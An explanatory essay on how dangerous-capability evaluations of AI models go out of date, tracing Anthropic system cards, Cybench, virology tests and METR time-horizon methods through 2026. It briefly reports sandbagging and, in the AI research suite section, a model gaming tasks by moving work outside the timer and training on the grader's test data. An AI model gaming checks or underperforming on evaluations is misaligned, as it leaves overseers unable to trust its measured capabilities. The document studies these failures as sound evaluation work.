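# Outdated dangerous-capability evaluations: why they are kept, what that costs and how they can be replaced

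## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and how does one go out of date?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Most of these tests check whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks, or whether it could automate so much AI research that progress outruns any check on it. The companies that build the most capable models run the tests before release and publish many of the results. A few government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also run tests. Decisions to release a model rest partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review whose advisory panel was nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations.

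Dangerous-capability evaluations go out of date quickly, because models improve within months and testers keep finding ways to get better performance from a model they already have. A score can stay in a developer's reports long after it has stopped being relevant to the danger.

### What the tests look like

One example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used it on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In another test, the same model had to produce DNA fragments that would get past the screening of synthetic gene orders.

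Cybersecurity testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, a format from hacking competitions. The tester sets up a computer system with a security weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, that the model can reach by exploiting the weakness. The model succeeds if it returns the flag. CyBench, one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), consists of such exercises.

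Automated AI research is harder to turn into a task with a right answer. A tester may give the model code that trains a small neural network, ask it to make the code run faster without worsening the result, and record the speed-up.

A score of 60% or a fourfold speed-up means little by itself, so testers look for a human baseline, which is the score or working time of people on the same task. For a test of modelling and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Developers also use slower methods that don't produce a simple percentage score. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

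### From a score to a safeguard

How a developer responds to a score depends on its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the actions in these frameworks are "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold, the developer adds stronger safeguards or halts.

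Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one such framework. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. To assess a new model against this threshold, Anthropic runs its virology tests on several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Specialists write up the scores with the findings from red teaming and trials, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides what the results imply. If the model is or might be over the threshold, Anthropic applies filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. The scores go into the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model.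 Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports covering all its models, and uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the assessment in those reports.

Developers usually have to judge whether a model's scores mean it has passed a threshold, though how much judgement this takes varies. Bengio and colleagues list two developers, xAI and Magic, whose thresholds are scores on benchmarks (standardised tests). Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet give much advance detail on which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. A numerical threshold is only as good as the test it refers to. If the threshold is described in words, the developer can switch to a better test, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the switch was fair.

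A score has decision use if it bears on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and trend use if the developer reports it only for comparison with other models. The same test can move from one use to the other. For example, Anthropic treats its recent models as being over the known-weapons threshold as a precaution, and applies the safeguards on that basis. It also notes that where the safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. A virology score published under those conditions can still interest readers, but hardly any safeguard depends on it.

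### Why a low score reassures

A rule-out test is a test on which a low score counts as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. The reasoning runs backwards from the harm: find something that any model over the threshold would have to be able to do, and see whether this model fails at it. Anthropic reasoned along these lines in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It called the ability to pull together the published literature and give the guidance of a typical expert a necessary condition for the known-weapons threshold. A model without that ability is under the threshold. A model that has it may still lack everything else the harm requires, so a high score settles little. (Tests on which a high score is evidence of being over the line are rule-in tests. They are harder to build, since they have to come much closer to the harmful act.)

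These tests are useful to a developer mainly when the model fails them. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and otherwise needed stronger safeguards. A failure is good evidence of that distance only if the task is necessary for the harm and the model failed for lack of ability. A clumsy prompt or a refusal to answer also produces a low score, so testers put a lot of work into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget they use to bring out a model's best performance.

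Rule-out arguments began to fail in biology in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers announced they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Four ways a test goes out of date

The best-known way is saturation, when strong models score so near the top of a test that it cannot tell them apart. Suppose a developer has 100 questions on laboratory work with viruses. Working virologists average 40, and the developer decides that any model scoring under 30 is clearly below the threshold. Last year's model got 22. This year's three candidates get 95, 96 and 96. The developer can no longer rank the three or use the test to show that any of them is below the threshold. The high scores don't make them dangerous, since answering questions is one necessary step among many. A score of 30 would already have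 been too high to rule a model out, long before the test saturated. The test can still rule out weaker models, such as a small one that gets 15. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the same point about saturated benchmarks in general, which can still work as a coarse filter when they can no longer rank strong models.

Better elicitation can show that an old score was too low. Suppose a model solves 6 of 40 capture-the-flag exercises with a bare prompt and one attempt at each. The developer's threshold is 15, so it releases the model. Eight months later, an outside team gives the same model better tools and ten attempts, and it solves 19, which means it was already over the threshold at release. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving the model tools, rewriting prompts after studying failures, testing versions without safeguards and reporting the highest score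 it sees. Even so, refusals lowered some of its biology results for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version with the safeguards removed, but that version occasionally refused too. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it does worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed this in experiments.

A sound test may also end up measuring the wrong ability because the threat model has changed. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with a model, and by what steps. Suppose a developer worries about amateurs and tests whether a model can explain published laboratory methods. Its advisers later conclude that the more likely threat is a funded team of trained biologists, who already know the methods but lack someone to design a new agent. If the next model explains methods badly but designs agents very well, it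 will get an accurate low score on a test that doesn't measure the ability the developer now worries about.

Such definitions do change. In April 2026 Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The company conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already did this by making people more productive in general. By July the threshold was the ability to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. A test that matched the April definition may therefore not show whether a model meets the July one.

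Finally, an evaluation can go out of date because of a fault in the test itself, which can push scores up or down. If 10 of the 50 answers in the marking key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 80% and can't reach a threshold of 85%. This problem would be easy to miss while the best models scored 20%. If the questions have leaked onto the web and into training data, a model might score 90% from memory but only 50% on comparable new questions. In a rule-out test, the wrong key does more harm because it leads the developer to clear models that ought to raise concern. The leaked questions cause a false alarm, which creates extra work for the developer and perhaps leads to unnecessary safeguards.

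An example with invented numbers illustrates how poor elicitation differs from saturation. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over the threshold. With good elicitation, 5% of models over the threshold would fail the rule-out test, as would 80% of models under it. If the new model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 0.7% (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, against 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). If elicitation is so weak that 60% of models over the threshold fail, and still 80% of those under it, the same failing score lowers the chance only to about 7.7%. A developer who doesn't know that the elicitation was weak will still think the chance is 0.7%.

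A changed threat model causes a similar problem, because a model that is dangerous by the new route may well fail the old task. When a rule-out test is saturated, by contrast, every strong model passes, dangerous or not, so the estimate stays at 10%. Anyone who looks at the score can see that it gives no reassurance about a strong model, whereas a score from an under-elicited test gives false reassurance.

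### How common saturation is

The broadest count is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 widely used language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, with 14 in the very high group. The paper drew its candidates mainly from 61 reports by major developers and tested whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark was larger than chance variation would produce. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by its standard error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high.

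On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of 2,500 questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, which gives an index of 0.22.

"Nearly half" is less certain than it sounds. The index measures bunching anywhere on the scale, so LiveBench gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues, when they are being strict, call this stagnation, because the models have stopped separating without nearing the ceiling. The count also depends a good deal on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results, so the 500 problems in MATH-500 count as about 22. With all 500 counted, its index falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which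 is low on their scale. When they used full test sizes for the whole set, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five bands from very low to very high.

Age had a weaker effect on saturation than one might expect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant, although age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The figure for the younger benchmarks fits a remark by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

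Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive. Akhtar and colleagues also recorded known faults, such as leaked questions and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60. Those benchmarks were more saturated than the rest but also much older, so it is unclear whether the faults contributed to the saturation.

All 60 are general tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, coding and language. None is a dangerous-capability evaluation, so the survey gives no rate for those, and the evidence on them comes from developers' own accounts. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". It therefore relied more on trends in performance, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from its staff about the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it called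 inherently subjective.

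## Which outdated tests have developers kept, and which have they dropped?

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's evaluations, but it continued to publish scores from some of them. Its system cards are useful for tracking individual tests because the company sometimes explains there why it kept or dropped one. Anthropic's Mythos models are its most capable, Opus models come next, and Sonnet models usually trail both.

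After Anthropic called a test uninformative, it typically kept the test in the cards for another release or two to compare models, then dropped it. The main exception is a test of influence campaigns, which was still relevant to a threshold when the company declared it saturated.

### The AI research suite

Anthropic used its automated AI research suite, a set of programming and machine-learning tasks, as a rule-out test for its threshold on automated AI research. The tasks include speeding up a kernel (a piece of low-level code), building a forecasting model, training a simulated four-legged robot and writing a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run. Anthropic estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach given results. On the kernel task, a 4-fold speed-up counts as one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up as eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up as forty.

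With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic could no longer use test scores alone to judge that a model was below its capability threshold. The threshold at the time was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that it had "roughly reached" the scores set in advance for a simple rule-out. Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold, but based this partly on a staff survey and general impressions of the model.

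Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect these tests to be "load-bearing" in future, because of a change in when it would argue that a model was safe. If a model crossed the threshold, the safety framework required Anthropic to argue that the model was well enough aligned or monitored not to pose an unacceptable risk of pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided to write that argument for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold, so crossing it mattered much less.

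Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 again reported that the model had roughly reached the marks. It described the decision as "primarily informed" by staff impressions and the survey, which in November had only supplemented the scores.

By April 2026 at the latest, Anthropic was calling the suite saturated. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said that the results no longer gave evidence that a model was below the threshold, and that the models just before it had also beaten the top human scores. It had stopped reporting most of the tasks whose scores are capped, because recent models got similar scores on them. It kept the rest "to have a point of comparison" with earlier models, and noted under the results that they were "not used for the RSP [Responsible Scaling Policy] determination".

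The company published more of these scores in June, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Put together, four of the tasks look like this:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× | 372× | 431× | 285× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.80 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
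| Simulated robot score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 19.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Compiler tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 90% = 40 hours |

Tasks without a maximum score can still rank models that have passed all the human marks. On the kernel task, a model can reach 431×, although the top mark is 300×. But the ranking is unreliable because scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Opus 4.6 got 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one, a bigger jump than the one from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. On the standard results alone, Opus 4.6 would seem worse at this task than its predecessor.

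The April scores had other problems. Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and ran Opus 4.6 again. Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways the company had not seen before on these tasks. On a language-model training task, it moved the work into a part of the program that the timer did not cover. On the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic threw out those runs and checked the top scores by hand.

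By June Anthropic described the suite as "no longer critical" for deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold, and kept it for Sonnet 5 as a direct comparison. Anthropic then used that comparison to help decide whether Sonnet 5 had crossed the threshold. It had already judged Mythos 5 to be under the threshold, because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic reasoned that both conclusions also applied to Sonnet 5, which scored well below Mythos 5 on the suite. The company did not run a new staff survey for Sonnet 5 or calculate the model's score on the combined capability index that it uses for its strongest models.

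Anthropic could not use the suite to show that a strong model was below the threshold, but could still use it to show that Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, which it had already cleared on other grounds. That seems a reasonable way to treat a smaller model, though it relies on the judgement about Mythos 5 being right and on the suite ranking models roughly correctly on the ability that matters. The suite was not really saturated for Sonnet 5 anyway, since the model missed the forty-hour marks for both kernels and forecasting.

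In September 2026 Anthropic did not run the suite on Claude Mythos 5.1, because the results had stopped being a significant part of its threshold decisions. Opus 4.5 had reached the marks about ten months earlier. Anthropic had since changed the threshold to whether a model could replace all its researchers and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, so the suite would have been older than the threshold it was used to assess.

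Outside testers ran into the same limit. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests models' ability to work autonomously, gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier testing. METR (2026) concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks and would need to build harder ones. Based partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, it still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

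In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on one task, a "speedrun" in training a small language model on a budget, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR's summary also appears in the system card for Mythos 5.2.

### Cybench

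Anthropic dropped Cybench much faster. The benchmark consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four hacking competitions, and Anthropic uses 35 of them because of limits in its own testing setup. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the abilities of the strongest models. It still published the result as part of its general coverage of hacking skills, but said it was considering whether to keep reporting tests of this type. By the end of June it had dropped Cybench, which is not among the four cybersecurity tests in the Sonnet 5 card.

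In the April card, where it declared Cybench finished, Anthropic also reported grading errors that had marked successful answers as failures. Some of the earlier scores therefore needed correcting even to show a trend, and Anthropic warned that its new figures for older models might not match those it had published before.

By then, Anthropic seems not to have been using Cybench to make decisions. It restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because, in Anthropic's own tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. There was also no obvious threshold for a Cybench score to cross. The four threat models that Anthropic assessed under its safety framework in that card concern weapons and autonomy, and the card covers cybersecurity in a separate section.

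In April, Anthropic recommended CyberGym as a replacement, saying it better reflected a model's ability. Each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks gives the model a rough description of a known vulnerability in real open-source software and asks it to reproduce the vulnerability. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, which left some room for higher scores. CyberGym was in the June card, but the capability tests in the September card's cybersecurity section no longer include it.

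### The virology questions

No model has come near the maximum on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic was still running it in September 2026. Experts who took the test averaged 0.221, and Anthropic counts a model's result as notable if it matches that average. Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 and Mythos Preview 0.574. In June, Sonnet 5 scored 0.45, below Opus 4.7 at 0.50 and Mythos 5 at 0.56. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on a version of the test that Anthropic had updated to suit newer models.

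All of these scores are at least twice the expert average, so the test stopped being useful for ruling out strong models long before it got close to saturation. It still plays a small part in decisions. Anthropic described the June results as evidence that Sonnet 5 needed the safeguards for known weapons, and the September results as support for the view that Mythos 5.1 may be over that threshold. But Anthropic would have applied those safeguards anyway, as with its other recent models. A low score might have mattered more, because if a future small model did worse than the experts, Anthropic would have some grounds for treating it differently.

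For Sonnet 5, the only new evidence on biology also came from the virology test and the other automated tests. Anthropic skipped expert red teaming and human trials because the model did not advance the frontier.

The company also kept two long virology tasks, in which the model plans how to acquire a dangerous virus. A score above 0.80 counts as notable. On the first task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, Mythos Preview 0.81, Opus 4.7 0.82, Sonnet 5 0.79 and Mythos 5.1 0.81, all within 0.02 of the threshold. Anthropic attributed Sonnet 5's result partly to answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewards, and mentioned that outside databases had restricted the model's requests during some runs. It didn't think the shortfall was meaningful, and a score of 0.81 would probably have changed nothing either.

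Anthropic dropped other biology tests in April 2026. It left out those that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also dropped an automated set of creative biology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio because expert red teaming had replaced it, and a set of short computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored. Anthropic said all of these tests had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments.

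Anthropic kept its old scoring measures for the RNA task, which has a human baseline from 57 people. Before the Mythos 5 card, it reported how well a model's predictions matched the true values across all the sequences, and how good the model's best design was. It has since found that the predictions for the top 5% of sequences and the median quality of a model's designs separate recent models better. It now reports all four measures, but its thresholds for a notable result, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant, still apply only to the old ones. Anthropic's reasons were consistency with earlier cards and with how the human participants were judged.

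This could matter more than the virology scores, because the task is relevant to novel weapons and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is still below the threshold for such weapons. The score levels that might raise an alarm are set on the measures that distinguish recent models less well. In practice, the September decision rested more on weaknesses that expert testers found, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

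### The DNA screening test and its concern levels

SecureBio's DNA screening test became outdated because the test itself was faulty, although it showed no sign of saturation. It covers ten pathogens and several screening methods, and Anthropic attaches two levels of concern to the results. In September, Anthropic wrote that it reported the test "for completeness" and planned to drop it from future cards. It was increasingly worried that a good score was weak evidence that a design would work in a real laboratory. The automatic grader might reject some valid designs and pass others that would fail.

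Anthropic had meanwhile changed what counted as concerning:

| Card | Low concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | All 10 pathogens, on at least one screening method | At least 1 pathogen, on every method |
| Sonnet 5, 30 June 2026 | All 10 pathogens, on at least one method | At least 1 pathogen, on every method |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | All 10 pathogens, on at least one method, meeting all five grading criteria | All 10 pathogens, on every method, meeting all five grading criteria |

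The high-concern level is now much harder to reach. A model used to reach it by succeeding on every method with a single pathogen, but at some point between 30 June and 1 September this changed, and a model had to succeed with all ten. In the passage that sets out the new levels, Anthropic said it had updated the virology test but did not mention that the levels had changed.

There is a fair case for the new version, because under the old one a model could reach high concern without reaching low concern. For example, a model that succeeded on every method for one pathogen and failed completely on the other nine would have reached only high concern. Under the September definitions, any model at high concern is also at low concern, as most people would expect. Anthropic could have fixed this by making low concern easier to reach, but it made high concern harder to reach instead.

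Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen of ten, which is far short of low concern. Whether it would have reached high concern under the June rule depends on whether it succeeded with that pathogen on every method. In June, Sonnet 5 had succeeded with five pathogens on at least one method. The fall from five to one doesn't show a drop in ability, because the two cards describe success differently and Anthropic doesn't trust small differences on this test.

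The new definition probably did not change the safeguards, which Anthropic would have applied anyway, but it makes the published series harder to use. Someone comparing only the cards' labels would not know that "high concern" meant something else in September.

### A saturated test that still bore on a threshold

Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets its obligations under laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It sets two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can both run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

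Anthropic gives the model simulated social media platforms and tells it to run an influence campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario the model tries to lower turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. The simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can post, which tests whether the model adapts. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, using a version of the model with reduced safety training, and reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

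| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The Mythos 5.1 scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. It said the test appeared to be saturated and no longer distinguished clearly between levels of ability near the threshold. It also noted that Claude simulated the campaign's targets, while Tier 2 depends partly on how real people respond.

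I find the second reason more convincing than the saturation argument. A model that can fool simulated users may fail with real ones, so a high score can't establish that the model has reached Tier 2. That was equally true before scores were high. Anthropic could use the test to show that a weak model was below Tier 2, but it had no comparable way to show that a strong one had reached it. Saturation makes it harder to say how far past the threshold a model is. But if the developer was looking for a score in the Tier 2 range, it is less clear why a score near the top of the scale should cast doubt on whether the model has reached the threshold.

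Anthropic said it would keep improving its safeguards while it built a more realistic test. It also reported that the fully trained versions of its models refused these tasks.

Anthropic introduced the test's current method in the Opus 5 card on 24 July 2026 and described it as saturated on 1 September, but used the test again three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the reduced-safety version of the model was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The November card for Mythos 5.2 still has a section on influence campaigns, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

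### SWE-bench Verified and the refusal tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests to check each solution. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so it is hard to know whether a given score is too high or too low.

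Anthropic took longer to stop using SWE-bench Verified. It used a subset of the harder problems as a dangerous-capability evaluation, in the autonomy tests of its November 2025 and February 2026 cards. The April card dropped the subset from its autonomy section, but Anthropic still reported the full benchmark among its general coding results in April and June. By September it was reporting other versions of SWE-bench there and had dropped Verified. Moving a test from the risk section to the general section lets a developer keep tracking the trend after it stops using the test for threshold decisions. Anthropic did the same with BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, between February and June.

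Refusal tests saturate as well. OpenAI has called its standard disallowed-content test saturated. That test measures how reliably a model declines to produce forbidden material, not whether it could produce it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had built several harder safeguard tests because older ones were nearing saturation. On its single-turn election test in September, every model declined between 99.67% and 100% of the harmful requests. A test with longer conversations gave scores of 87% to 93%, but its margins of error are so large that it barely separates the models either.

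Refusal tests are easy to confuse with dangerous-capability evaluations because both appear in system cards and developers call both "saturated". A top score on a refusal test is mildly good news, since the model behaved well on every prompt in the set, but a top score on a virology test means the developer has lost its evidence that the model is weak in virology.

### How much the old scores decided

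The record shows that outdated tests were used mostly to track trends. Once Anthropic had called a test saturated or unreliable, it usually either said outright that the score no longer counted or used the score to support safeguards it was going to apply anyway. The two clear exceptions are the influence-campaign test, which bore directly on Tier 2, and the AI research suite, which helped to clear Sonnet 5 by comparison with a stronger model.

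This pattern relies on developers' own accounts of how much weight they gave a score, which outsiders have little way to check. It also may not hold at xAI and Magic, whose thresholds are benchmark scores, so an outdated test there would still be used in decisions until the company rewrote the threshold.

| Test | When the developer called it uninformative | Why it still reported the score | Decision use by then | When it dropped the test |
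|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research suite | "Roughly reached" in November 2025; saturated by April 2026 | Comparison with other models | None for Mythos Preview; indirect for Sonnet 5 | Not run for Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
| Cybench (Anthropic) | April 2026 | General coverage of hacking skills | None apparent | Gone by the Sonnet 5 card, June 2026 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Anthropic) | Not called uninformative in the September 2026 card, though scores are at least twice the expert average | One of several tests for known weapons | Slight: supports safeguards already in place | Still in use in September 2026 |
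| DNA screening test (Anthropic) | Doubts in earlier cards, repeated in September 2026 | "For completeness" | Slight: same safeguards | Still reported in September 2026, with a plan to drop it |
| Influence-campaign test (Anthropic) | September 2026 | It bears on Tier 2, and then gives a comparison | Yes: Anthropic classed Tier 2 as inconclusive | Run again for Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| Older biology tests (Anthropic) | By April 2026 | Not reported | Very limited even before | April 2026 |
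| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 (OpenAI) | General coding result (Anthropic) | None after it left Anthropic's autonomy section | February 2026 (OpenAI); gone by September 2026 (Anthropic) |

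## What is a stable test worth?

Anthropic's usual reason for publishing scores from an outdated test was to compare the new model with earlier ones. A fixed test makes these comparisons more precise and gives researchers a consistent scale for measuring how fast models improve. It can also let a developer apply its judgement about a strong model to a weaker one without repeating the whole assessment.

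### Precision

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 68 of 100. The gap of 0.08 could come from a real difference in ability or from luck. To judge which, statisticians divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if testers repeated the test with new tasks. By convention, they treat a gap of about two standard errors or more as unlikely to come from luck alone.

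If the two models took different tasks from the same pool, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n] = √[(0.60 × 0.40)/100 + (0.68 × 0.32)/100] ≈ 0.068

where p and q are the shares that A and B solved, and n is the number of tasks each attempted. The gap is then about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by that much or more about one time in four.

Now suppose that both models attempted the same 100 tasks, with these results:

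| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 57 | 3 |
| A fails | 11 | 29 |

Only the 14 tasks on which the models differ help to show which is better. If b is the number that only B solved and c the number that only A solved, the standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √[11 + 3 − 64/100] / 100 ≈ 0.037

The same gap of 0.08 is now about 2.2 standard errors. To get that precision with separate tasks, the testers would need about 340 tasks for each model. (With only 14 tasks to go on, the formula is slightly generous. If each of them were equally likely to go to A or B, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 3 would turn up 5.7% of the time.)

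Using the same tasks helps because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If the models' successes were unrelated, both would solve only about 41 of the same tasks instead of 57, and there would be no gain. Real scores do depend heavily on which tasks a model gets. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails another third, and has results that vary between attempts on the rest.

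A developer needs the results for each task to do this calculation. Someone who knows only the totals, 60 and 68, can calculate only that the gap is between 0.9 and 2.9 standard errors, depending on how much the two sets of solved tasks overlap. Developers mostly publish totals in system cards, so readers learn less from a fixed test than the developers do.

### How METR measures progress

METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos 5, measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, on which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models usually finish them several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

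METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it can't get a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed. METR then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

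log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The number α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would have an 80% horizon of only about 26 minutes.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. This doubling time can be much more reliable than the horizons, because many errors affect every model alike. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

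*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. It reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort long horizons more than short ones and so change the doubling time.

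Some errors do affect models unequally. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its analysis had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. It added that its results were becoming more sensitive to such analysis choices as the tasks saturated. A fixed test therefore gives the most reliable trend while the models are well within its range.

### What changed when METR revised its tasks

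In January 2026 METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. No model had changed, but the horizons did:

| Model | Horizon on old suite (minutes) | Horizon on new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
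| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizons fell for the old models and rose for the new ones, so progress looked faster. If every horizon had risen by the same percentage, the growth rate would have stayed the same. For models since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. The two figures come from slightly different sets of models, but METR thought the new tasks probably had a different spread of difficulty.

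Mixing the two scales can distort comparisons between models. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one would give a 40-fold increase, which is wrong on both scales.

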